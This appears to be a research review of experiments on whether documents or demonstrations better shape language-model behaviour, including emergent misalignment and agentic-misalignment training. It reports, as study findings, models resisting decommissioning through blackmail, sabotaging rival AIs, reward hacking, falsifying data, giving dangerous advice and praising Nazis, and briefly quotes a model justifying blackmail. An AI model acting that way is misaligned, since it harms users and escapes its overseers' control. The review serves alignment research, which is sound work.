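The held-out rules in Dispatch are the weekly limit on runs and the tie-break on deferrals. Both appear throughout the charter documents, but in the finetuning demonstrations neither decides which crew gets the run. For this test, the researchers dropped the ambiguous examples. In every demonstration, the charter and the coin rule disagreed, and the response followed the charter.

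The control learned the other five clauses almost perfectly from demonstrations alone, so the documents had nothing to add there. On the two held-out clauses, GLM-4.5-Air complied in 53% of cases with the charter documents and in 19% without them. For Gemma 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The documents clearly helped, but even with them, the better model broke the held-out rules in nearly half of the cases that depended on them.

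One reason may be that the demonstrations did contain information about these clauses. A model that sees 8,192 assignments in which deferrals never affected the outcome has some evidence that deferrals don't matter. The tie-break is also hard to apply, because the model has to notice that crews are equal on two earlier criteria before it answers. Repeating the test with the full charter in the prompt would show how often a model can apply these two clauses at all.

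The charter is also a demanding test because its clauses form a procedure, and nobody could work out the rule about deferrals from the rule about skill. A model constitution is supposed to contain principles from which many specific decisions follow, like the single value behind the cheese preferences. The held-out clauses mostly test whether a model uses a particular rule it has read, so a poor result doesn't necessarily mean that a model would do as badly with a broad principle.

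### Worked examples in the documents

About half of the charter documents contained demonstrations, in the form of worked examples in which a clerk applies the rules to a case and selects a crew. The rest described the rules and their purpose without following a case to a decision. The 53% and 37% therefore measure the combined effect of statements and demonstrations.

To separate the effect of the descriptions from that of the worked examples, Baines and colleagues replaced the worked examples of the two held-out clauses with the same number of tokens of description. They report that the documents' benefit was "reduced by a factor of 0.73" in GLM-4.5-Air and by a factor of 0.35 in Gemma 27B. This could mean that the benefit fell *to* these fractions of its former size or *by* them. For GLM-4.5-Air, compliance would be about 44% on the first reading and 28% on the second, compared with 19%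 for the control. For Gemma 27B, it would be about 30% and 33%, compared with 26%. On both readings, the descriptions had some effect on their own and the worked examples increased it.

An experiment with Gemma 12B gives a clearer result. The researchers removed the worked examples for every clause and then used ambiguous finetuning. The control chose the charter's crew in 22% of cases, the model with the usual documents in 65%, and the model with descriptions only in 37%. Descriptions alone therefore produced 15 points of the 43-point increase, or about a third. Neither version of the documents improved results much on the held-out clauses in this smaller model.

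The coin documents were almost as effective without their worked examples. The model chose the cheapest crew in 79% of cases without the examples and 81% with them, compared with 69% for the control. Perhaps a model can learn a rule like "choose the cheapest crew" without examples, but needs them to learn a procedure with seven clauses. If so, the value of a demonstration depends on how hard the statement is to act on. But the coin documents had a small effect on this model even with the examples, so a difference between the two versions would be hard to detect.

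Even the descriptions could include short illustrations. One sample memo compares two named crews that are tied on the earlier criteria, one with three deferrals and the other with one, and explains that the clerk must consider deferrals next. This is nearly a demonstration, so the third of the effect that remained may overstate what statements alone can do.

A stricter design keeps the behaviour out of the documents. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) trains models on documents about what the authorities in a setting reward, to test whether the models act to earn reward. The documents never describe a model acting on this information, because the trained model could imitate such examples. To keep them out, the researchers checked each underlying description of the setting by hand. In some settings, however, the trained models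 had trouble recalling what the documents stated, so a null result there could be due to poor recall.

### Python 4

Baines and colleagues also tested held-out rules with an invented programming language, "Python 4". The finetuning demonstrations were solutions to coding problems and used four of its rules, such as ending each line with two semicolons and counting list items from one. Four other rules appeared only in the documents, including that AND must be written in capitals and that a negative index removes an item from a list instead of counting from the end.

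The table shows how often models used each group of rules on questions designed to require them. The number of documents rose with model size.

| | Before finetuning on code | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated rules, Gemma 4 12B | 16% | 81% | 83% |
| Demonstrated rules, Gemma 4 31B | 39% | 91% | 88% |
| Demonstrated rules, GLM-4.5-Air | 76% | 90% | 91% |
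| Held-out rules, Gemma 4 12B | 48% | 25% | 9% |
| Held-out rules, Gemma 4 31B | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| Held-out rules, GLM-4.5-Air | 75% | 68% | 50% |

Before finetuning on chat demonstrations of Python 4, the models already used the held-out rules fairly often. Finetuning on demonstrations of the other four rules then made them use the held-out rules less, which surprised the researchers. In Dispatch, the documents only partly filled a gap in the demonstrations. In the Python 4 experiment, training on correct but incomplete demonstrations also removed some of what the models had learned from the documents.

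The solutions in the finetuning data may explain this. The researchers had selected solutions that used none of the held-out rules, so the models saw up to 1,024 finetuning examples without a single capitalised AND. They could have learned that Python 4 programs don't follow those rules. Ordinary forgetting during finetuning could also explain the result, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

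Baines and colleagues conclude that the documents did not produce generalisation to the held-out rules. That conclusion seems too strong for the largest model, which still followed those rules half the time after 1,024 examples, while a control that had not read about Python 4 never did. Results also differed between rules, which the average does not show. Gemma 4 31B's use of capitalised AND and similar words rose from 38% to 60% after 256 examples, then fell to 28%. But the documents contained a lot of sample code, so these results, too, reflect a mixture of statements and demonstrations.

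As training went on, models solved more of the coding problems whose reference solutions used held-out rules, but almost always without applying those rules. For example, they multiplied two matrices with nested lists instead of the language's special operator. The higher success rate, which at first looked like evidence that models were applying the rules, was therefore misleading.

### One training run in an invented world

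Each percentage from Dispatch rests on about 3,000 assignments, so its standard error is roughly one percentage point at most if the assignments are independent. That error covers only the choice of test cases. Most conditions had a single training run, and another run with the same data might have given a noticeably different model. This matters most for isolated results, such as the resistance of GLM-4.5-Air's coin documents, and least for the damage from conflicting examples, which appeared in several models and with different amounts of documents.

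The evidence also comes mainly from one setting, Dispatch. Python 4 supports the finding about held-out rules, but Baines and colleagues studied it less thoroughly and did not use it to test ambiguous demonstrations. Nothing in Dispatch's terse responses reminds the model of a charter, which could put the documents at a disadvantage. The researchers checked this with Gemma 12B by adding phrases that presented the assistant as a dispatch clerk and, in one version, mentioned the charter. Neither addition had a strong effect.

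Baines and colleagues followed public recipes, and companies that train leading models may have better methods. The study's instruction stage used only about a tenth of the tokens in Olmo 3's full post-training and included no reinforcement learning. A longer and more varied process could make a model better at using information from its training documents, or weaken the documents' influence further, as reinforcement learning on ambiguous cases did in a separate Dispatch experiment.

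### Faster learning from unclear examples

Statements might also help a model recognise a pattern while the demonstrations are still unclear. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested this in *Out-of-Context Abduction* with three chatbots, two from Berglund and colleagues. The third, Axolotl, answers with words that begin with vowels. The researchers finetuned GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers that described the chatbots, after checking that none of these examples showed the behaviour.

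They then finetuned the model on examples of Axolotl's behaviour that never mentioned its name, in seven rounds of 50 responses each. In the first round, 30% to 40% of the words in each response began with a vowel, close to ordinary English, and in the last round more than 90% did. After four rounds, half of the words in the model's own answers began with vowels. A control without the descriptions needed all seven rounds to reach the same level.

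The model may have inferred from the early examples that it was supposed to be Axolotl, and then used the description to anticipate the later training. Inferring the best explanation from observations is called abduction. The model was more likely to answer "Axolotl" when asked its name after each of the first five rounds than before the first, which fits this account. However, the rate peaked after the second round and was below its starting point by the sixth. Imran and colleagues suggest that the model may have been forgetting the descriptions by then.

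The experiment resembles the one in which only the copy trained on descriptions of Pangolin discovered the reward for German. One advantage is that the descriptions and examples were both in chat format. But the result covers only one chatbot, and the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no significant benefit. The control also skipped the first round of finetuning. A better control would have been finetuned on 300 descriptions of other chatbots, since training on any short questions and answers might change how a model responds to later examples. In a related test, Imran and colleagues put sample responses in the prompt and asked the model who it was. GPT-4o identified itself as Pangolin in at least 84% of cases when the prompt included answers in German, compared with 49% without them, but it failed to identify the other two chatbots.

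### Limiting what a model learns from bad examples

Some researchers use documents to stop a model from drawing a broad lesson from bad demonstrations. A model finetuned on a narrow kind of misconduct may start to misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Documents might prevent this by giving the model a narrower interpretation of the examples.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) reports some success. After finetuning on risky advice, models without the special midtraining gave misaligned responses 49% of the time on near tests and 41% on far tests. One version of the midtraining cut these rates to 21% and 17%. Midtraining also helped when the documents concerned other kinds of unsafe behaviour rather than risky advice in particular. A simpler method, which changes the prompts used during finetuning instead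 of adding documents, did better on the near tests and about equally well on the far tests.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an unsuccessful attempt with a similar aim. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, which presented reward hacking as compatible with good conduct because it helps developers find weaknesses in their training tasks. Training the model to hack rewards still led to broader misalignment. The two studies differ in their models, documents and later training, so comparing them does not show why only one set of documents changed what the model learned from its later training. The Llama model was already a finished assistant when it read the documents, which may have been too late for them to affect how it understood that training.

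## How far demonstrations carry without any statements

Researchers have finetuned models on very narrow demonstrations, without any documents, and changed how the models behaved in conversations on completely different subjects. A claim that statements generalise further than demonstrations has to hold against these cases too. Some evidence supports one argument for using documents, which is that demonstrations only teach a model how to handle similar cases. For example, a set of Anthropic demonstrations nearly copied the company's misalignment tests and still barely helped.

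### Insecure code and bad advice

The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 by finetuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests and responses. In each response, the assistant wrote Python code with security flaws that the user had not asked for, and gave no warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the effects in conversations unrelated to code: the model praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice.

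In the usual test for emergent misalignment, a model answers eight open-ended questions, and a second model grades the answers for alignment and coherence. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) asked four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters each question 30 times. After finetuning on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave coherent but misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. Copies finetuned on good advice in the same fields did so at most 0.4% of the time, so the harmful content caused the difference.

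In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the effect by training models on bad advice in eight fields. A GPT-4o model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers also made a reasoning model misbehave broadly, so the effect doesn't depend on copying somebody else's responses.

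Demonstrations of good behaviour generalised just as easily. Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code model on secure code for 35 steps, using four examples per step, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Training it on the same amount of correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%, even though the advice was unrelated to code. However, this training returned the model to its earlier behaviour, which may be much easier than teaching it something new.

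### The prompt still matters

Finetuning sets in these experiments usually contain only misconduct, whereas a developer's data would be mixed. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chats. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22% of the time.

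They found the same pattern with recipes. In one dataset, 20% of the recipes were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. A model trained on this dataset gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a *fishing* trip. *Activation Oracles* (2025) similarly reports negligible emergent misalignment in five of six models trained on narrow data mixed with chats.

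These demonstrations generalised to very different subjects, since a recipe doesn't show how to treat a bored traveller. In the mixed datasets, though, the effect appeared mainly when something in the prompt resembled the training data. A test of far generalisation that changes the subject but keeps the format could therefore overstate how far demonstrations generalise, and one that removes every cue could hide what the model has learned.

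Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, finetuned models on harmful responses from a grid of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). The misalignment spread more strongly to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. A developer who trains a model on harmful medical advice should therefore expect more misalignment in its financial advice than in its medical summaries.

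How far a behaviour carries also depends on how well the model learned it in the first place. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that the rate of a trained persona outside its training domain often follows from the rate inside it, through a straight line on the probit scale:

$$\Phi^{-1}(F) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(N)$$

*N* and *F* are the near and far rates, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the results. Training methods meant to limit the spread mostly moved models along the line, reducing near and far rates together. If demonstrations reach a near rate of 95% and statements only 60%, that gap alone could make their far rates differ. Researchers should therefore compare the two at equal near rates, or compare the fitted lines.

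### Old bird names and favourite teams

In a later 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues finetuned a model to use outdated names for birds, and it then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century. A tester can check for this by asking the model what year it is. The bird names are harmless and the change in behaviour is strange rather than malicious, so misconduct isn't the only kind of behaviour that can spread from narrow demonstrations.

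Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with such side effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find 6,575 more. Each contains about 150 ordinary-looking chats, and training a small model on them makes it more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. In 63% of trials, machine-learning researchers who read a sample of the datasets correctly identified a behaviour that the dataset would induce, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A leading language model was correct in 86%.

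The number of datasets is weak evidence of how often ordinary demonstrations have effects far from what they show, because the search kept only the datasets that worked. The threshold was also fairly low, since a dataset only had to raise the behaviour above its usual range and produce at least three responses that showed it. The search does show that a developer cannot rely on reading demonstrations to predict how a model trained on them will behave.

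Predictions can also fail because the expected effect never appears. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) finetuned two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on just under 100 examples each, one to name favourite teams from the American South and the other to name teams from coastal states. Terry expected the Southern model to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal, and tested this with nine questions chosen in advance, such as how much the model supported gay marriage on a scale from 0 to 9.

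Both finetuned models changed in much the same way, with no clear political lean. The original model gave gay marriage a 9 almost every time, whereas both finetuned models occasionally gave it a 1. Both also supported gun rights more than the original did and often gave the immigration enforcement agency ICE a 0. When Terry asked for reasons, some answers were incoherent, and in others the model said it had meant to give a different number.

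The two models hardly differed, and only a difference between them could show an effect of the teams' regions. Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions, which the original model usually declines to do, or that finetuning made them less coherent. Training a third copy on favourite colours would help to test both explanations. The study is therefore good evidence that narrow demonstrations can change unrelated answers, but not that the model inferred political views from them.

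### Rewarding good conduct

OpenAI has tested whether training can spread good behaviour as widely. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes machine-written conversations in 12 domains, designed to test 15 traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. In one conversation, a director expecting important visitors wants the lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter, which would take a firmware update while most of the robots are working. The grader rewards a plan that avoids the update or, if that isn't possible, limits it to a few charging robots and sets conditions for stopping.

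Because this is reinforcement learning, the conversations are not demonstrations in the strict sense. A grader scores responses against written criteria, and the model learns from the score. Jagadeesh and colleagues also did no synthetic document finetuning beforehand to bring out the traits. The experiment therefore tests how far rewarded behaviour generalises when researchers add no statements about it.

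The trait conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and the rest was OpenAI's standard mixture. A baseline model used only the standard mixture, with the same amount of computation. The table compares each of four versions of the 5% with that baseline.

| Content of the 5% | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 domains | 53 independent evaluations | Better on 44 (30 significantly), significantly worse on 3 |
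| No health or science | 10 health and mental-health evaluations | Improvement across the set |
| Health only | 19 evaluations outside health | Better on 17 (14 significantly), significantly worse on 1 |
| All 12 domains, rewarded for general helpfulness | 10 representative evaluations | No significant improvement |

The most striking result came from the health-only run, whose score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.14 to 0.40 on impossible coding tasks that tempt a model to cheat. The run without health is a weaker test than it may seem, because Jagadeesh and colleagues removed health and science only from the 5%, and OpenAI uses health data at several other stages of training. The last row shows that the model improved only when the reward favoured the traits, so the conversations alone were not enough.

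The average trait score on new conversations of the same kind rose by 0.20, from 0.41 to 0.61. The average gain across the 53 independent evaluations was 9 percentage points. The two scales are probably not comparable, but if they were, a little under half of the first gain would have carried over to the independent evaluations.

Refusals account for some of this. The trained model refused 24% of the prompts in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13% for the baseline. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only the prompts that neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, with an average gain of 0.11. But seven of the 20 measured the trained traits directly. The average gain was 0.20 on those seven and 0.06 on the other 13, and it was below 0.02 on five of the 13. Training therefore still had an effect on evaluations that didn't directly measure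 the trained traits, but a smaller one than in the headline figures.

The trained model was also harder to push into bad behaviour. A prompt to act as a bad medical adviser lowered its average health score from 0.46 to 0.34, while the baseline's fell from 0.40 to 0.14. A prompt encouraging careful medical advice helped both models about equally, so the trained model had not just become less responsive to prompts. After finetuning on bad medical advice, its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had received no reinforcement learning. Training on the standard mixture might therefore have given the same protection.

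### The entanglement objection

Nothing in the bird demonstrations concerned the nineteenth century except the names themselves, so to get from those names to the wrong year, the model must have learned in pretraining that they belong to that period. Insecure code may work in a similar way. A model has read a great deal about people who plant security flaws, and it may use those associations to infer what kind of speaker would give such responses. If so, an experiment comparing statements with demonstrations would be comparing new statements with demonstrations that generalise partly because of statements the model read in pretraining.

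A control from the original work on insecure code supports this. The assistant still wrote insecure code in the training data, but users asked for it for educational purposes. The finetuned model showed no emergent misalignment on the standard questions. Dubiński and colleagues later found misalignment in a GPT-4.1 model trained this way when the test prompts resembled the training prompts, so the educational reason limited the effect but did not remove it.

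Studies of models' internal activations also provide evidence. Wang and colleagues found a feature, a direction in the model's activations, that strongly controls emergent misalignment and responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the relevant part of a model's activations is present before any misaligned finetuning. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for text that activates such features and found many stories of villains and domination. Finetuning on these pages did not produce coherent misalignment, but finetuning on machine-written chats based on them did, in up to 10% of the largest model's answers, compared with 4% for chats based on random pages. Vetter and colleagues suggest that finetuning may attach a character learned in pretraining to the assistant.

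Documents can apparently change the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour, but not always. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which documents that separated the two eliminated the emergent misalignment. A similar attempt with Llama 3.3 70B failed.

Other results fit the objection less well. If models readily used what they had read about speakers, Terry's two models should have moved apart politically, because pretraining text surely links the American South with conservatism. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that four models became misaligned after narrow finetuning, whether researchers had filtered out documents about AI during pretraining or added them. This counts against an explanation based only on text about AI, but all four models could still have learned about human villains. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*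 (2026) proposes that the finetuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. Some of the spread of misalignment would then come from this damage rather than from an inference about the speaker, which would also fit the incoherent answers in Terry's study.

Even if the objection is right, models could be generalising from the finetuning demonstrations with the help of other demonstrations in pretraining, rather than *statements*. Villains' speeches, nineteenth-century bird books and science fiction about AI are all closer to demonstrations. Pretraining text contains so much of both that nobody can tell from a finished model which is responsible.

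### Reversing the association

Askin and colleagues came closest to separating these possibilities. They pretrained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences of symbols, with no human language. Each task had two equally valid kinds of answer, and the researchers arbitrarily called one "misaligned". After finetuning on "misaligned" answers in one domain, the model also gave them in others. So some generalisation of this kind requires neither statements nor knowledge of villains. But it dropped sharply when the task changed, and the experiment had no equivalent of a model finetuned on bird names giving the wrong year.

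As the share of "misaligned" answers in pretraining was raised from 32.5% to 100%, the spread to other domains stayed between 15% and 18% on the easiest task but rose from about 7% to 15% on the hardest. Earlier examples can therefore affect how far a model generalises from later ones, at least on tasks it has not learned well. The experiment did not include statements.

A sharper test would keep the finetuning demonstrations fixed and reverse what the earlier text links them to. Suppose researchers invent a people called the Tarn, who have their own names for birds. They train four copies of a model on different documents:

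| | Tarn are careful with money | Tarn are reckless with money |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | Encyclopedia entries on their bird names and their dislike of debt | The same entries, but on their love of gambling |
| Demonstrations | Letters in which Tarn writers use the bird names and turn down loans | The same letters, but the writers borrow to gamble |

The researchers then finetune all four copies on the same chats, in which the assistant uses Tarn bird names and never mentions money. Afterwards, they ask each copy for financial advice. They also have to run this test before the finetuning, because the documents alone might change a copy's advice.

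If the chats make the advice more careful in the left column and more reckless in the right, the earlier text determines which way the demonstrations shift the advice. If this happens only in the bottom row, the effect of demonstrations can depend on earlier demonstrations, but there is no sign that it depends on earlier statements. An effect in the top row would confirm the entanglement with statements. If the chats change all four copies in the same way, the cause is probably something general about the finetuning, as it may have been with the sports teams.

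Researchers cannot use an invented people to measure how much of the insecure-code effect comes from real text about malicious programmers. They would have to add or remove such text during pretraining or midtraining. Vetter and colleagues describe the same kind of intervention as the direct test of their own explanation, but it was beyond their computing budget.

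## Comparing demonstrations, explanations and documents on far tests

Training on insecure code or old bird names changed models in ways that nobody had planned. Developers usually want a particular change, such as an agent that never resorts to blackmail, and they have to decide what training data to write for it. In 2026, several teams compared the options on far tests. Their results favour data that include reasons, but the best of those data were explained demonstrations. The evidence on declarative statements alone is thinner and less consistent, and much depends on what each comparison held equal:

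| Comparison | Held equal | Not held equal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude: near-copies of the test, with and without ethical reasoning | Model, type of scenario, number of chats (in a repeat) | Everything else in the responses |
| Claude: advice chats against near-copies | Model and tests | Tokens, situation, effort spent on drafting |
| Claude: constitution documents against none | Later training on ordinary chats | Total amount of text |
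| Qwen: documents and demonstrations against demonstrations alone | Model and model spec | Total amount of text |
| Qwen: three kinds of model spec | Five core rules, tokens of training data | Length of the shortest spec |
| Gemini: documents against chats | Model and intended traits | Format and content |
| Llama: animal-welfare documents against question-and-answer pairs | Model, number of examples | Tokens, format and content |

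### Near-copies of the test

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the kind of scenario it was failing. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios built like their agentic misalignment evaluations, in which the assistant has a strong goal and finds an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. A language model then checked the responses and removed any in which the assistant acted unethically. The first dataset contained about 10,000 chats, or 30 million tokens, all showing the desired behaviour in almost the same situation as the test.

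Training on these chats reduced the average misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. Choosing responses by their scores from Anthropic's preference model, which normally guides reinforcement learning, worked even less well. The researchers think the preference model, like Claude, was poor at identifying good behaviour in such scenarios.

The researchers then kept the same kind of scenario but changed the responses. To generate the new responses, they added instructions to the system prompt, such as to work openly within established rules, to object to unjust ones, and to leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before finetuning the model on the responses. The best set of instructions reduced the misalignment rate to about 3%. Results were similar when the researchers repeated some comparisons with exactly 8,000 chats in each dataset, so the number of chats doesn't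 explain the difference.

Two sample responses show what changed. In one, written without extra instructions, an assistant that assesses damaged boats declines to sabotage a rival system, reasoning mostly about its goals and the rival's safety record and giving integrity one sentence. In the other, written with the best instructions, an assistant responsible for security declines to alter performance data. It says this would be falsification, objects that the measure used to judge it is unfair, and plans to raise the matter through proper channels. The second assistant spends more effort on its obligations than the first.

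Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The comparison supports this, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons, because the second assistant also acts differently by raising an objection with the people in charge. A stricter test would remove the reasoning from the better responses and keep the actions the same.

Another of their variants suggests that something besides reasons also helps. The researchers added a prompt to the training data telling the assistant to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, and followed it with a well-behaved response. This reduced misalignment more than the same kind of response without the prompt. The prompt makes the demonstration harder, because the assistant has to go against its instructions to behave well.

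### Advice on somebody else's dilemma

In the most efficient dataset, the assistant no longer faces a dilemma itself, and instead advises a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round some form of oversight.

One user, for example, designs cybersecurity for a regional power grid. Staff must approve any defensive measure that could affect more than 10% of the network's capacity, a rule introduced after an automatic response cut off 47,000 customers. Attacks now move faster than staff can approve a defence, so the user asks whether to raise the threshold to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to name a number. It asks what went wrong in the earlier incident, suggests automating only measures that are easy to reverse, and asks whether the approval process could be quicker.

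In this chat, nobody threatens to replace an AI and the assistant has no tools. Yet training on 3 million tokens of such advice brought the misalignment rate to about 1%, while reaching the same rate with the *improved* near-copies took about 85 million tokens.

The advice chats are explained demonstrations, in which an assistant responds well to a plan that would break a norm and gives reasons. The result therefore does not show that statements work better than demonstrations. The advice does include general claims about what people should do, and no chat shows the assistant itself turning down a chance to blackmail someone, but the model still learned from examples of an assistant exercising ethical judgement. No comparison model was trained on the same reasons in a manual or an essay, with no assistant giving advice, so the experiment does not test what the statements would have done alone.

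The advice was also closer to the test than the changes in format and situation suggest, because its content was aimed at the same weakness. The researchers began by describing to Claude the problem of a model that takes extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked for relevant principles from the constitution. Claude then wrote scenarios to test those principles.

Some of the advice did carry over into the model's reasoning. In a sample from before the training, a model threatened with decommissioning writes that blackmail is an "ethical gray area" and that its goal justifies it. In a sample from afterwards, the model considers five options, rejects blackmail as manipulative, and accepts the decommissioning because the company's leadership approved it. These samples are weak evidence because they were hand-picked and because, as described earlier, what models say can differ from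 what they do. But they are consistent with the fall in the misalignment rate.

### One rewrite made most of the difference

To produce the advice, the researchers had Claude draft and revise each user's request, then write a first response under instructions to follow the constitution. A new copy of Claude then read the whole chat alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit that section as well as possible.

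The researchers tested the two rewriting steps by leaving them out. When they didn't revise the requests, the misalignment rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full version's rate. When they skipped the final rewriting of the responses, it was 19%, hardly better than the 22% before this training.

This result complicates the argument for including reasons in demonstrations. Claude had already written the first responses with the constitution in mind, and advice on a difficult decision nearly always includes some explanation, so those responses probably included reasons too. If they did, 3 million tokens of explained demonstrations had almost no effect until somebody improved them. Kutasov and colleagues don't establish what the improvement was. The final responses may have contained better arguments, more consistent values or more of the constitution's content. In the last case,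 the constitution's statements would have reached the model through the assistant's advice.

The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on data that the same model had written and rewritten, so a more capable teacher does not explain the result. The model could evidently give the better advice when shown the right section, and training made it behave that way without the section.

The ablation also gives reason for caution about every other comparison in this field. Two versions of one dataset, with the same kind of content in the same format, led to misalignment rates of 19% and 1%. If a team compares polished documents with first-draft demonstrations, or the reverse, the difference in polish could easily affect the results more than any difference between statements and demonstrations.

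### A wider audit

Training on the advice and training on the larger set of improved near-copies each lowered scores on the three evaluations to about 1%, so these evaluations can't show which model behaved better in general. They were also a near test for the model trained on near-copies but a far test for the model trained on advice.

Kutasov and colleagues therefore ran an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a broader range of misconduct and resembles neither dataset. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of models trained on about 30 million and 85 million tokens of near-copies. The researchers report that training on near-copies did not reduce misalignment in this assessment, so little or none of the large gain on the near test carried over.

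This is better evidence about generalisation than the 28-fold difference in tokens. But it still compares two sets of explained demonstrations, and the set that looked more like the test did worse. A developer could reasonably conclude that demonstrations should not resemble the evaluation too closely, without concluding anything about declarative statements.

More varied training also helped in a different experiment, which used reinforcement learning on chats where users make harmful requests. The researchers kept the requests unchanged but added more elaborate system prompts and descriptions of tools that were of no use for the requests. The model improved faster on the agentic evaluations than one trained on the plain chats, by a small but significant amount. Some of the difference between chats and agentic tasks therefore seems to be superficial, and developers can reduce it without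 adding reasons to the training data.

### Documents and stories about Claude

Declarative statements play a larger part in Anthropic's experiments with synthetic document finetuning. Anthropic trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories, then on a small set of ordinary chats so that it could act as an assistant. The comparison model was trained on the same chats but no documents. With a large corpus that emphasised the stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

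None of the text was written to target blackmail, so this is a far test in content as well as format. But many of the stories narrated an AI's thoughts as it kept its composure, set boundaries or dealt with self-criticism in ordinary difficult conversations, so they are closer to explained demonstrations than to statements. The other documents were not purely declarative either, since the instructions for writing them allowed quotations from Claude and sample conversations as long as Claude's conduct fitted the constitution.

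Adding about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. If those factors applied to the best result, the blackmail rate without the stories would have been between 25% and 57%. The documents about the constitution could therefore account for most of the improvement or little of it. The researchers are also unsure whether the stories need to emphasise psychological health or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would work.

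The 19% for documents and the 1% for advice come from different experiments, so they don't show that advice is better. The 19% is the rate on the blackmail test, in models that began as base models and had little chat training. The 1% is an average over three tests, in a finished assistant whose rate started at only 22%. The amounts of text also differ enormously. One of the document corpora contained over 300 million tokens and left the blackmail rate at 25%, and the rate was still falling as the researchers added more. Anthropic compared identical content as documents and as chats, but measured recall and stated values rather than blackmail.

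OpenAI used a similar amount of text but saw no comparable effect on its chat and agentic tests, so the size of the corpus can't explain Anthropic's result. Anthropic's documents described in detail a particular character, the assistant it was training, which may have helped. But the two companies' models, tests and later training also differed.

### Documents followed by demonstrations

Developers can use both kinds of data, and the clearest results come from doing so. Li and colleagues, whose cheese experiment used preferences that fit more than one value, also tested their method on agentic misalignment. In this test, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can try to prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee.

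For this experiment, the researchers wrote a model spec about self-preservation. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. They trained Qwen models on documents about the spec, then on short chats in which the assistant behaves as the spec intends.

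For comparison, the researchers trained other models on chats alone. In one version, the responses included written-out reasoning, as in the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, an existing method. The table gives average misalignment rates; they repeated the training four times.

| | Before this training | Demonstrations with reasoning | Documents and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
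| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Li and colleagues report that neither documents nor demonstrations alone came close to the combination. This is clearly true for Qwen2.5, but for Qwen3, demonstrations with reasoning achieved 40 of the 47 points on their own, which many developers would call close.

Documents followed by demonstrations *without* reasoning also did better than demonstrations with reasoning in both models. Reasons in the documents could apparently replace reasons in the responses. This may help developers who prefer not to train a model's written reasoning directly because doing so might make it less informative to monitors.

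The Qwen models had already completed their assistant training when they were trained on the documents, like the Llama model in the failed attempt to present reward hacking as compatible with good conduct. Training on documents at this stage evidently doesn't always fail.

The researchers also varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. Combining the two did better at every size. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many demonstrations to reach the same misalignment rate. Qwen3 needed about a sixtieth as many without reasoning, and a tenth as many with reasoning.

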